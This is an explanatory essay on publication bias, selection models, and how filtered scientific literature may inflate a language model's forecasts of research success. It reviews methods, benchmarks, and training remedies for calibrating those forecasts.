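When a literature is too small for an analyst to estimate the filter, the analyst can assume several ratios and calculate the base rate each implies. McShane and colleagues think this is the best use of selection models in general. Because the corrected estimate depends so much on the assumptions, they prefer a range of estimates to a single one.

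The corrected average effect is a weighted mean. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) follows Mathur and VanderWeele in counting each study without a significant positive result η times as heavily as one with such a result, and uses the corrected analysis to predict what a new study will find. For any fixed η, a poor estimate of how much effects vary makes the estimated average less precise but doesn't invalidate it. However, the calculation doesn't test whether the chosen η is right.

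Schimmack takes the range of ratios from z-curve to answer the objection that the analyst chose an unrealistic one. In a meta-analysis of social priming, which studies whether subtle cues change behaviour, z-curve estimated a discovery rate of 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 42%. The corresponding ρ is about 2.4, with a range from 1 to 7. Schimmack then fixed the weight in a step-function model at each of these values, and the average effect ranged from 0.07 to 0.37 standard deviations. The reported average before correction was 0.37, so the data are consistent with anything from no inflation to an effect five times too large.

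### Missing studies and altered results

All these methods model a filter that hides results. P-hacking instead changes results, by adjusting a study or its analysis until the result is significant. In *Modelling Publication Bias and p-Hacking*, Moss and De Bin (2020) illustrate the difference with Alice, an editor who accepts or rejects studies according to their p-values, and Bob, a researcher who can make any study reach whatever significance level he wants. The studies Alice rejects go unpublished, while Bob's are all published with altered results.

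The difference matters for base rates. Suppose there are 1,000 studies, half testing effects that don't exist and half testing real effects with 80% power. A success is a significant result in the expected direction. Honest analysis would yield about 12 successes by chance and 400 from real effects, a base rate of 41%. Now suppose Alice publishes only the successes, while Bob keeps running fresh, independent analyses of each study until one succeeds. The last row of the table shows what a perfectly fitted selection model would infer from Alice's record and from Bob's.

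| | Alice's journal | Bob's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Published studies | 412 | 1,000 |
| Positive share | 100% | 100% |
| Share that test a real effect | 97% | 50% |
| Inferred base rate | 41% | 5% |

The 5% is correct for analyses but not for studies. Bob needs an average of 40 analyses to get a success when the effect doesn't exist and 1.25 when it does, so his 1,000 successes took about 20,600 analyses. Andrews and Kasy note that their model covers this kind of p-hacking, with each analysis treated as an attempt. But a forecaster who uses the 5% to estimate how often a study succeeds will be far too pessimistic.

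Researchers who p-hack usually drop participants or switch outcomes within one dataset rather than collect fresh data for each attempt, and their results tend to bunch just below p = 0.05. Schimmack expects this to lower z-curve's estimate of the discovery rate, and considers the error conservative because it overstates the bias. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a literature, but for calibration, underestimating the base rate is no better than overestimating it.

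Moss and De Bin model p-hacking as a mixture in which some studies are p-hacked to reach one significance level, some to reach another, and some are not p-hacked. In their model, p-hacking leaves the distribution of true effects in the record unchanged, while Alice's filter favours larger effects. But it may be impossible to tell from the published results which process produced them. If Alice had received 20,000 studies of nonexistent effects and 625 of real ones, her journal would contain 1,000 successes, the same number as Bob's papers, with the same distribution of z-values. Someone would need to know how many studies there were to tell the two cases apart.

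## Would a selection model give a reliable estimate for a training corpus?

For a field whose papers report test statistics, such as psychology, a selection model could probably give a range of plausible selection ratios, but the range would often be too wide to tell a base rate of 10% from one of 40%. The usual models can't produce an estimate when papers give no standard errors, as is common in machine learning.

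### Tests against large replications

In a large replication, many laboratories run the same preregistered study and publish the result whatever it is, so the estimate should be nearly free of filtering. *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects*, by Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, covers 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a replication of this kind. The meta-analytic estimates were nearly three times as large as the replication estimates on average, and significantly larger for 12 of the 15 effects. The paper also tests three corrections: the three-parameter selection model, PET-PEESE, and trim-and-fill, which adds studies that seem to be missing from one side of the average. None brought the meta-analytic estimates much closer to the replication estimates.

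The corrections may not be the only problem. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the data under a worst-case assumption, that significant positive results are infinitely more likely to be published than others. Under that assumption only the other results are informative, so they averaged those alone, which was possible for 13 of the effects. The average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but the estimate still exceeded the replication's for eight of the 13. If a gap remains after removing every significant positive result, a preference for publishing such results can't fully explain it.

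This argument assumes that published nonsignificant results are typical of all nonsignificant results. If journals prefer results that narrowly miss significance to results near zero, even the worst-case estimate is too high. But Lewis and colleagues also have some evidence for another explanation, which is that the replications may measure a weaker version of the effect. In one series of replications, the first attempt found an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original study. After the researchers eliminated several small differences between their method and the original, the effect rose to 0.71. In large replications, every laboratory usually uses the same materials, whereas researchers running ordinary studies often adapt theirs to the people they are testing.

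The relevant attempts for a base rate are the ones researchers ordinarily make, using materials they have adapted. A correction could have been roughly right about those attempts even if it failed to match the replications.

### Borrowing a ratio from elsewhere

Li, Tan and colleagues' *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* assumes a selection ratio instead of estimating one from the literature under study. It takes a ratio of 4.70 from earlier work on developmental psychology and uses it to forecast two large replications with infants. Both replications had already finished, but the first author hadn't seen their estimates.

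ManyBabies 1 tested whether infants prefer the high-pitched, lilting speech that adults use with them. The uncorrected average from the literature was higher than 89% of the 104 replication estimates, while the corrected average was higher than 53% of them, close to the ideal 50%. The correction reduced the average overestimate from 0.36 standard deviations to 0.06. Li, Tan and colleagues also fitted a selection model to the 51 published estimates. It showed no evidence of a filter and raised the average effect from 0.69 to 0.92, further from the replication estimate of about 0.35.

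Correcting with the assumed ratio helped much less for ManyBabies 4, which tested whether infants prefer a character who helps over one who hinders. In the replication, 49% of infants chose the helper, so there was no sign of a preference. The correction reduced the average overestimate only from 0.30 to 0.24.

Li, Tan and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals that should have contained 95% of the replication estimates. For ManyBabies 1, the correction raised the share they actually contained from 88.5% to 95.2% in a model that adjusted for the infants' age, the language and the experimental method. For ManyBabies 4, the intervals contained 85% to 88% of the estimates with or without the correction.

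Two replications are too few to show that a borrowed ratio is generally better, and the figure of 4.70 comes from only five meta-analyses. But a few dozen studies contain so little information about how they were filtered that even a rough figure for the whole field may be more accurate than one estimated from those studies alone.

### Simulated literatures

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true effects and the filter, so the right answer is known. McShane and colleagues simulated sets of 20 to 100 published studies with selection ratios of 4 and 10. When the true effects varied between studies, the three-parameter model estimated their average reasonably well, but its confidence intervals were somewhat too narrow. This was an easy test because the simulated effects followed a normal distribution and the filter had a single step, as the model assumes.

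In *Correcting for Bias in Psychology*, Carter and colleagues (2019) added p-hacking and used sample sizes from real psychology papers. A co-author's summary on R-bloggers, *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, reports that when the literature was filtered, uncorrected meta-analysis and trim-and-fill almost always detected an effect that didn't exist. With no filter, the uncorrected average did better than any correction, even with some p-hacking. Correcting a field such as registered economics trials, where ρ may be close to 1, could therefore make forecasts worse.

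P-hacking adds a separate error. Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) found that, with the same sample sizes, p-hacking lowered every method's estimate by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. An error of 0.15 can halve the estimated base rate of significance. For example, a study with 50 people in each of two groups has about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.25.

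More encouragingly, *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta analysis of correlations* reports that PET-PEESE effectively removes selection bias under conditions typical of psychological studies that correlate two measures. But that finding is about the average effect, and an estimate for a corpus requires knowing how strong the filter is.

Schimmack tested how well two methods recover the strength of the filter across 5,184 combinations of effect size, sample size, type of filter and other factors. The filters removed 70% of nonsignificant results, which makes ρ about 3.3. The step-function model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about half the time. This rose to 94% when effects varied little, no significant result was a false positive, and the filter treated all nonsignificant results alike. A training corpus is unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

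The step-function model can even get the direction of selection wrong. In one of Schimmack's examples, the true effects had a skewed distribution with an average of zero. The filter removed half of the nonsignificant results, and a study's chance of surviving depended on its power. The fitted model estimated ρ at 0.83, which would mean that journals slightly preferred nonsignificant results, and its confidence interval excluded 1. The corrected average effect was 0.17, further from the true average than the uncorrected 0.13.

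In the simulations, z-curve's intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. Schimmack helped to develop z-curve, and the simulations reuse a design with which he and Bartoš had already validated its intervals, so an independent test might find lower coverage. The intervals are also wide. In the example with skewed effects, z-curve had more than 2,000 significant results, but its 90% interval for the difference between the published and true success rates still ran from −5 to 20 percentage points.

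The two methods also differ in how uncertain their estimates are on real data. For the 862 results in the social priming meta-analysis, the step-function model gives a range of 1.4 to 2.0 for ρ, while z-curve gives 1 to 7. The simulations suggest that the step-function model's range is too narrow.

### A procedure for a corpus

Nobody seems to have fitted a selection model to a language model's training text. A reasonable procedure would be:

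1. Choose one field and define an attempt and a success. For survey experiments, an attempt could be the test of a study's main hypothesis, and a success a significant result in the predicted direction.
2. Draw a random sample of the corpus's documents on that field, including press releases and textbooks as well as papers.
3. Use a language model to extract each result, its test statistic and standard error, and the study it came from.
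4. Have people code a random subset, and measure how often the language model misses successes and how often it misses failures.
5. Group all the documents that report the same result.
6. Fit z-curve and a step-function model to the distinct results, and report an interval for ρ.

The first obstacle is that few developers release their training text. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) worked around this by giving models an empty prompt and classifying the text they produced. Where the corpus was public, the share of academic text in a model's output correlated at 0.82 with the share in its training text. A researcher could count successes and failures in abstracts generated this way. But the count would reflect what the model had learned from the corpus, so the researcher couldn't separate the filter's effect on the text from changes made by training.

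The best precedent for the extraction is Briggs and colleagues' coding of political science articles. They spent months revising a codebook with four graduate assistants, who started 35 email discussions about unclear definitions. To validate the coding, two assistants and GPT-5 coded each article in a random sample. The team accepted an answer as correct if all three agreed, and otherwise a lead researcher decided without knowing who had given which answer. GPT-5 mini, the cheaper model that coded the full collection, found about 17 percentage points more of the features that were really present than the assistants did, at roughly a thousandth of the cost.

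Extraction errors act like another filter. If the language model finds 95% of the successes but only 80% of the failures, it multiplies the apparent ρ by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. The validation therefore has to measure the two rates separately. Even then, the validation can't reveal a mistake that all the coders make, such as overlooking a null result in a long results section.

Extracting z-values is harder than coding abstracts. Briggs and colleagues chose abstracts partly because a typical paper contains many tests of something other than its main claim. Some are placebo tests, where researchers hope for a null result because an effect would suggest a problem with the study. A program that collected every z-value would count those null results as failures. The language model would have to find the one test behind each main claim, and someone would have to validate its choices separately.

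### Repeated successes

Removing duplicates matters because the corpus may mention a success far more often than a failure. In the example of 1,000 attempts, suppose ten documents describe each of the 200 published successes and two describe each of the 80 published failures. The corpus then has 2,000 mentions of successes and 160 of failures. The odds of success among mentions are 12.5, compared with true odds of 0.25, so ρ is 50 when we count mentions and 10 when we count results.

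A selection model fitted to the mentions would not recover the 50. It would count ten reports of one experiment as ten experiments, so its interval would be much too narrow. If writers also prefer to repeat the most striking successes, large z-values would be overrepresented and the field would seem to have higher power than it does. The model would then overestimate the base rate and underestimate the strength of the filter.

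A better method would be to estimate the base rate from the distinct results, then divide the odds of success among mentions by the estimated true odds. Developers often remove copies of the same text before training, but that wouldn't usually remove ten journalists' accounts of one experiment. It isn't clear which ratio matters more for a language model's forecasts, so a careful study would report both.

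The final interval would probably be wide. Suppose 71% of the distinct results in a corpus are successes, and z-curve gives the same interval for the base rate as it did for social priming, 9% to 42%. The selection ratio could then be anything from about 3.4 to 25.

### Results without standard errors

A machine-learning paper may report only that a new method scored 81% on a test and the old one 79%, so a selection model has no z-value to use. An analyst can sometimes calculate the standard error from released data or models, but unreleased attempts will still be missing.

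Liu, Bertsch and colleagues compared 92 openly released language models to find out which design choices go with better performance. For each choice, they estimated how much better the models that used it scored on each of about six benchmarks, allowing for model size and the amount of training text. They then used PET-PEESE to correct for the tendency of noisier estimates to look larger. The corrected differences were small, at about 1.5 percentage points for rotary position embeddings, a way of representing word order, and 3.4 points for grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs.

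Six estimates are very few for fitting a line, and these aren't independent, because they come from the same models. The larger problem is that the data cover only released models. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that some designs may never have been trained or reported, and that they can't say anything about those. The 1.5-point figure may be a fair estimate of how much rotary embeddings help, but it doesn't show how many other ways of representing word order researchers tried and abandoned.

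### Filtering after publication

A selection model can detect a filter only if the filter changes the distribution of z-values. When researchers abandon null results or editors reject them, nonsignificant z-values become scarcer, and the model estimates the combined effect. If the corpus contains only a paper's abstract, the model can't estimate the effect of leaving out null results that appear in the paper's tables. Press releases and textbooks seldom give z-values. Developers also clean their text, sometimes by favouring pages that look educational, which probably means more established findings and fewer failed experiments.

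McShane and colleagues think that selection through the availability of studies probably matters at least as much as selection on results and is far harder to model. That may be true for a meta-analyst, but anyone with access to a training corpus can measure much of this selection directly by checking which published papers the corpus contains. Briggs and colleagues have released their coding, which includes roughly 680 articles with only null findings in the abstract and 31,000 with only significant ones. If a corpus contained 60% of the significant articles and 50% of the null ones, web collection and cleaning would have favored significant articles by a ratio of 1.2, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1.3. Multiplying this by the selection model's ratio for publication would account for selection at both stages.

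A selection model would not correct for every omission, because it estimates the success rate only for kinds of attempt that appear at least occasionally in its data. If the corpus has no dissertations, and students test riskier ideas than their supervisors do, the estimate could be right for journal articles but too high for the field as a whole.

### Mixed fields

Selection ratios and base rates both differ between fields, so an estimate for a whole corpus can be correct on average and wrong everywhere. Suppose researchers make 1,000 attempts in each of two fields, and every success is published:

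| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 50% | 5% |
| ρ | 2 | 30 |
| Published successes | 500 | 50 |
| Published failures | 250 | 32 |
| Positive share | 67% | 61% |
| Base rate after correction with the pooled ρ of 5.1 | 28% | 23% |

The two fields' published records look similar, although ideas are ten times as likely to work in field A. The pooled ratio of 5.1 gives the correct base rate for the two fields combined, 27.5%. But applying it to each field separately gives a success rate that is about half the true rate for field A and nearly five times the true rate for field B.

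Analysing each field separately avoids this error but leaves less data for each estimate. In Schimmack's simulations, z-curve had a good chance of detecting a filter only when there were more than 300 significant results, with a clear surplus just above the threshold. Many specialised fields have fewer than 300, and a forecaster usually wants the base rate for a narrow class of ideas.

### From the corpus to the model

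Even an exact selection ratio, ρ, for the corpus wouldn't show how far off a model's forecasts are. The model may have learned about failure from other text, or later training may have made its forecasts more optimistic. Measuring the pass-through, λ, requires the model's forecasts as well as ρ.

A regression across fields could estimate it. No published study has run one, so what follows is only a proposal. For each field, take a sample of attempts from a complete record, ask the model for the probability that each will succeed, and average the answers. With f for the average forecast, and logit for the log-odds of a probability, fit

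logit(f) − logit(π) = a + λ ln ρ.

The left side is the model's error in log-odds. The intercept, a, is general optimism, which is the same in every field, and λ measures the part of the error that grows with the filter.

The regression needs several fields because a single one can't separate the filter's effect from other optimism. The table shows what two hypothetical models would forecast for three of the fields with estimated ratios. In the first model, half of the filter's effect passes through and there is no other optimism (λ = 0.5, a = 0). The second model is unaffected by the filter but multiplies all odds of success by 1.7 (λ = 0, a = 0.55).

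| Field | Base rate | ρ | Forecast, filter only | Forecast, general optimism only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESS studies, 2002–2012 | 65% | 3 | 76% | 76% |
| Antidepressant trials | 61% | 9 | 82% | 73% |
| Registered economics hypotheses | 36% | About 1 | 36% | 49% |

Testing the models only on TESS studies would show no difference between them. The economics hypotheses distinguish the models best because they were hardly filtered, so any optimism must come from something other than filtering.

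Since ln ρ is the difference between the log-odds of success in the record and the true log-odds, the same equation can be written with the positive share, s:

logit(f) = a + (1 − λ) logit(π) + λ logit(s).

Apart from general optimism, the forecast is a weighted average of the true rate and the published rate, with λ as the weight on the published rate. The regression therefore needs the forecast, the true rate and the published rate for every field, all using the same definitions of attempt and success.

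Three fields would be far too few. Suppose ln ρ has a standard deviation of 1 across fields, and unrelated differences between fields shift the forecasts by about 0.5 in log-odds. The 95% interval for λ would then extend about 0.4 on either side of the estimate with ten fields, and about 0.25 with 20. Ten fields would barely be enough to distinguish a pass-through of zero from one of a half, and not enough to distinguish a half from three quarters. Testing more language models wouldn't make up for having too few fields, because the models share much of their training text and the fields' ratios stay the same.

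Finding 20 fields with complete records will be difficult, and filling the gaps with selection models would bias the result. If a selection model overestimates ρ for a field, it also underestimates π, so the same error appears on both sides of the regression and pulls the estimate of λ towards 1. If such errors make up a third of the variation in the estimated ln ρ, a trained model with no pass-through will appear to have a λ of 0.33, and one with a true λ of 0.5 will appear to have a λ of 0.67. Estimating π from one half of a field's data and ρ from the other half would remove the correlation between random errors, but not between errors caused by a wrong assumption in the selection model.

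Fields also differ in ways that may correlate with how strongly they are filtered. Researchers in heavily filtered fields may write more hopeful introductions, which would raise λ even if the missing failures had no effect. Strong filtering may instead have led to years of public argument about failed replications, which would lower λ. Adding measures of hopeful language and of discussion about failure to the regression might help, but each measure requires more fields.

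The estimate of λ also depends on how well the model tells good ideas from bad ones. Suppose half of a field's ideas have a 1% chance of success and half have a 39% chance, so the base rate is 20%. A model that distinguished the two kinds but had fully absorbed a tenfold filter would give them 9% and 86%. Its average forecast would be 48%, compared with 71% if all ideas looked alike, and the regression would put λ at 0.56 instead of 1. A model could therefore seem less distorted simply because it had become better at ranking ideas. Fitting the equation to individual ideas would avoid this but require the true chance of success for each kind of idea, which a complete record supplies only if it contains many similar attempts.

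## Can training correct the distortion?

Training on real outcomes can greatly improve a model's calibration, but nobody seems to have shown that it recovers the natural success rate of a filtered field. The most thorough study balanced its questions so that half of the hypotheses were true, and therefore couldn't test whether the model had learned the natural rate. Developers could also give more weight to the failures in their existing text or add missing ones. Reweighting appears to be untested, and the main experiment with added failures measured accuracy, not calibration.

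### Counting published failures more than once

The cheapest correction uses text that the developer already has. If successes are ρ times as likely as failures to enter the record, the training program can count each recorded failure ρ times. With s for the positive share and p for the model's probability of success, the loss becomes proportional to

−s ln p − ρ(1 − s) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals the base rate, π. In the example of 1,000 attempts, counting the 80 published failures ten times restores the true rate of 20%.

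The weights make a few documents very influential, so the 280 documents carry only about as much information as 122 equally weighted ones. That figure comes from a common rule of thumb, which divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, here 1,000²/(200 × 1² + 80 × 10²). This loss of information affects what else a model learns from the documents, such as which mechanisms look promising, more than it affects the overall success rate. A wrong ρ is a bigger threat to the success rate, since any error in it carries over to the reweighted rate.

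The weights may also have little effect on large neural networks. A network with enough parameters can memorise its training documents and give every recorded result a probability close to 1. The loss on each document is then almost zero, even when multiplied by ten, so the weights stop affecting what the network learns. Language models see most of their pretraining text only a few times, which limits memorisation, but repeating the same 80 failures ten times would encourage it. Sampling a tenth of the successes instead would avoid the repetition but leave only 100 documents.

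Weights also can't restore a kind of failure that nobody published. Suppose the 1,000 attempts include 550 large studies and 450 small pilot studies, and journals never print a failed pilot:

| | Large studies | Pilot studies |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, all published | 150 | 50 |
| Failures | 400 | 400 |
| Published failures | 80 | 0 |
| True success rate | 27% | 11% |
| Rate after counting failures tenfold | 16% | 100% |

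The overall rate is still exactly 20%, but the model would rate pilots as more likely to succeed than large studies, when large studies are in fact more than twice as likely to succeed. The example is extreme, but published failures probably differ from unpublished ones. A null result is easier to publish if the study was large or contradicted a famous claim. Counting such failures ten times could teach a model that careful tests of well-known ideas usually fail, while small, forgettable failures would still be missing from the training data.

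Reweighting can overcorrect, too. A model may already have learned from discussions of publication bias that published success rates are too high, and a pass-through of 0.5 could mean that it divides the published odds by about three. If it still did this after reweighting had brought the odds down to their true value of 0.25, its forecast would be 7% instead of 20%. Developers would therefore have to measure the forecasts again after reweighting the text.

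### Adding real failures

Recovering a random sample of the unpublished failures would be enough to fix the problem of missing kinds of failure. In the example, a tenth of the 720 missing failures, chosen at random and each counted ten times, would represent them all, including pilots. Archives such as the one kept by TESS could supply such samples for a few fields.

The best-known experiment in training on failures comes from chemistry. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model trained on US patents to predict the product of a reaction. They then trained it further in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on a smaller dataset of only successful reactions. The other was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when a separate classifier, trained to tell successful reactions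 from failed ones, classified its prediction as successful.

Training on failed reactions helped when successful ones were scarce. On a controlled dataset based on a chemical prediction tool, with 22 successes and 748 failures, reinforcement learning predicted the right product for 58.6% of successful test reactions. Fine-tuning reached 54.9%, which was no better than the original model. With 220 successes and the same failures, fine-tuning was more accurate, at 68.5% compared with 63.2%. On results from real laboratory screening, reinforcement learning was more accurate both when successes were scarce (64.4% compared with 61.0%) and when they weren't (89.1% compared with 87.7%).

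The two methods differ in how they train the model as well as in whether they use failures, so the improvement can't be attributed to the failures alone. The experiment also provides little evidence about base rates, because Toniato and colleagues measured accuracy only on reactions that had worked. A model that expected every reaction to work would not have scored any lower. Lee cites this result, and another in which a generative model improved from failed attempts alone, as early evidence for publishing failures. Both results show that failures contain useful information, but a model could learn from that information without learning how common failure is.

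Lee also warns against treating all failures alike. Some come from flawed methods, some are sound tests of ideas that don't work, and in some cases nobody can tell which. This matters for forecasts about true effects. In the earlier version of the example, where 300 of the 1,000 attempts test a real effect with 55% power, 135 of the 800 nonsignificant results come from real effects. Adding all 800 to the training text gives the right base rate of significance, but a model that took each one to mean "the idea is wrong" would be mistaken in roughly one in six cases. Lee proposes testing whether failures help more when the model is also told their causes, but hasn't run the experiment.

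### Synthetic failures and provenance labels

Developers can invent failures when real ones are unavailable. *Enhancing chemical synthesis* does this for predicting reaction conditions, because databases drawn from the chemical literature contain few low-yield reactions. Toniato and colleagues argue that invented failures need to be plausible, because a plausible but wrong product shows a model where a reaction stops working, while pairing chemicals with random, unrelated products teaches it little.

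Synthetic failures can improve discrimination in this way, but they can't be used to estimate a base rate, because the developer decides how many to write. Adding 720 failures to the example gives a success rate of 20%, and adding 1,800 gives 10%. The developer would still have to estimate ρ to choose the right number. If a language model writes the failures, their content will also reflect what the model learned about failure from a filtered literature.

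Provenance labels wouldn't require a ratio. The developer would mark each document with its source, such as "standard journal article", "Registered Report" or "trial registry", and the model would learn a separate success rate for each. A user could then ask for a forecast under the label of the least filtered source. Unlike weights, labels wouldn't make some documents count more than others.

A label stands for every difference between one source and another, including differences unrelated to filtering. If researchers choose Registered Reports for claims they distrust, the model will learn a rate for distrusted claims. In a field with no unfiltered source, the model would have to borrow the label's effect from another field, where the effect may be different. For antidepressant trials, the odds of success in journals are about 9 times the odds in the FDA's list. Dividing the odds for standard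 psychology papers by 9 would lower their positive share from 96% to 73%, which is still far above the 44% in Registered Reports. Whether language models would generalise from labels even this well is an open question.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Instead of changing the text, a developer can train the model to forecast results it hasn't seen and reward it according to what happened. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that rewarding a model only for correct answers can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves, because this reward penalizes confident errors no more than cautious guesses. It also describes a remedy from Damani and colleagues, who add a Brier score to the reward.

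Training can improve calibration in forecasts of world events. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and had better calibration after training with proper scores. They also warn that answers to resolved questions may already be in a model's pretraining text. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a model on questions that events had since settled, and tested it on 500 generated questions and 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus. The training improved accuracy and calibration more than repeated prompting did, and the model beat much larger ones.

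*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) applied the same method to medicine. Training lowered an open model's Brier score from 0.199 to 0.145, and its calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) from 0.127 to 0.040. In the tenth of cases with the highest predicted risk after training, events were 3.07 times as common as in the whole test set. The overall rate must therefore have been below 33%, so calibration improved on a test set where the two outcomes were not equally common.

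### EDB-Bio

The study closest to the problem of judging scientific ideas is *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026). It introduced EDB-Bio, the benchmark on which frontier models stated probabilities that were too low. EDB-Bio draws its hypotheses from three large biological datasets. A typical hypothesis from Tahoe is that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. In DepMap, the hypotheses are that a line of cancer cells needs a certain gene to grow, and in the GWAS Catalog, that a genetic variant influences a trait such as cholesterol.

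Each of the three datasets supplied 32,000 hypotheses for training and another 2,000 for the main test. The model reads a hypothesis and two to 16 results from related experiments, then estimates the probability that a withheld experiment supports the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is about a drug and a gene, the experiment supports it when it shows a statistically significant change of at least a certain size in the predicted direction.

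The three trained models, called Ibis0, all started from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. One states a probability immediately and another reasons first. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the forecast's Brier score. The third is a classifier that outputs a number instead of text and was trained to minimise logarithmic loss.

The table compares them with two frontier models and the open model before training. AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows the Brier score after Platt rescaling, a simple adjustment to the finished forecasts.

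| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

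The frontier models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but answering 50% every time would have given a better Brier score. Training improved both calibration and discrimination. For the version that answers immediately, the calibration error fell from 0.310 to 0.032. Some of the withheld test results had appeared as evidence in training questions, including 53% of those from the GWAS Catalog, but removing those results changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

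Igoe and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. Telling the models to start from a prior of 50% improved calibration modestly but made discrimination worse. Platt rescaling multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by one constant and adds another, both chosen to fit known outcomes. It removed most of the frontier models' disadvantage, so their main problem was the scale of their probabilities. But the method requires known outcomes from the same domain, and the classifier still did clearly better because rescaling doesn't improve the ranking of the forecasts.

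Training also changed how strongly the models reacted to evidence. Before training, the version of Qwen3 that answers immediately changed its log-odds about eight times as much as each new result justified. After training, its changes were close to the right size. The classifier had the best Brier score but still overreacted by a factor of more than two, so a model can make good final forecasts and still overreact to individual results.

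Better probabilities helped with choosing experiments only when a program used them to calculate which experiment would be most informative. With the classifier's probabilities, the program's first choice reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits. When asked directly for the best experiment, models reduced uncertainty by at most 0.062 bits, and the trained model did no better than the others.

### Transfer to a new domain

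Most fields have no large set of known outcomes, so a correction learned in one field would have to work in others. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the domains and tested it on the third. The last two columns of the table show how much of the improvement from full training remained when the model had not trained on the test domain.

| Domain left out | Brier score | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept |
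|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe (drugs and genes) | 0.254 | 86% | 10% |
| DepMap (genes that cells need) | 0.234 | 64% | 0% |
| GWAS Catalog (variants and traits) | 0.299 | 58% | −7% |

Calibration carried over to new domains, but discrimination didn't. Correcting a base rate is a matter of calibration, but this result may not show that training can do it, because Igoe and colleagues had balanced every domain at 50%. A model that learned only to centre its forecasts on 50% would have become better calibrated in all three domains. They acknowledge that this may explain the transfer. The model clearly beat a constant 50% forecast only on DepMap.

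In DepMap, only 9.7% of all gene and cell line pairs are dependencies, meaning that the cells need the gene. Balancing the questions at 50% therefore works like a filter with a ρ of about 9. If nothing else about the sample had changed, a model perfectly calibrated on the benchmark would greatly overestimate the chance of a dependency in ordinary pairs. When it predicted 50%, the true chance would be about 10%, and when it predicted 90%, about 49%.

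The balancing also makes the frontier models' results harder to interpret. A forecaster who knew only DepMap's natural rate of positive results, 9.7%, and gave that probability for every hypothesis would score 0.41 on the balanced test, much worse than one who knew nothing and always said 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had their largest calibration errors on Tahoe and DepMap, where positive results are naturally rare, and did better on the GWAS Catalog, which consists mostly of significant associations. Claude Opus 5's errors were 0.33 on Tahoe, 0.31 on DepMap and 0.08 on the GWAS Catalog. Some of the models' apparent pessimism may therefore have come from knowing correctly how rarely such effects occur. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since telling the models about the 50% rate helped only a little.

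Tahoe and DepMap come from systematic screens that record both negative and positive measurements, so a follow-up could train and test models on the natural proportions. It could also test whether a model trained in a domain where 10% of hypotheses are true adjusts to one where 40% are.

### Ranking two ideas

Someone choosing between ideas may not need a base rate, because a model can pick the better of two ideas even if it greatly overestimates each one's chance of success.

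In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two machine learning methods had done better on more benchmarks. Each pair of methods came from a paper that had compared them on several benchmarks. An answer counted only if the model picked the same method when the order was reversed. With a tool for finding earlier papers, the model's accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs was about 52% without training and 77% after training on 6,000 pairs. On 45 pairs from natural language processing, the trained system got 64% right, while the majority vote of five experts got 49%.

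Filtering can still affect the answers. Papers typically compare a new method with older ones, and few report that the new method lost, so a model could score well just by picking the new method. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study, and it was right 63.6% of the time. Accuracy may have dropped because these ideas hadn't been filtered by publication, but the set is small enough that chance could explain much of the drop.

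Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. They made 11,488 pairs of research ideas from leaderboards, which are public tables that rank methods by their benchmark scores. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On leaderboards from other areas, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, the best trained version was correct 49% of the time and GPT-5 46%. As in EDB-Bio, accuracy depended heavily on training in the same area.

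A laboratory can't decide from a ranking alone whether to run either experiment. An idea with a 2% chance of success ranks above one with a 1% chance, but both will almost certainly fail. A pair can provide an absolute answer if one member is always the best existing method, because the new idea succeeds if it is better than that method. But predicting whether it will succeed again requires the base rate, which the filter has already inflated in pairs taken from published papers.

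### Training on a registry of trials

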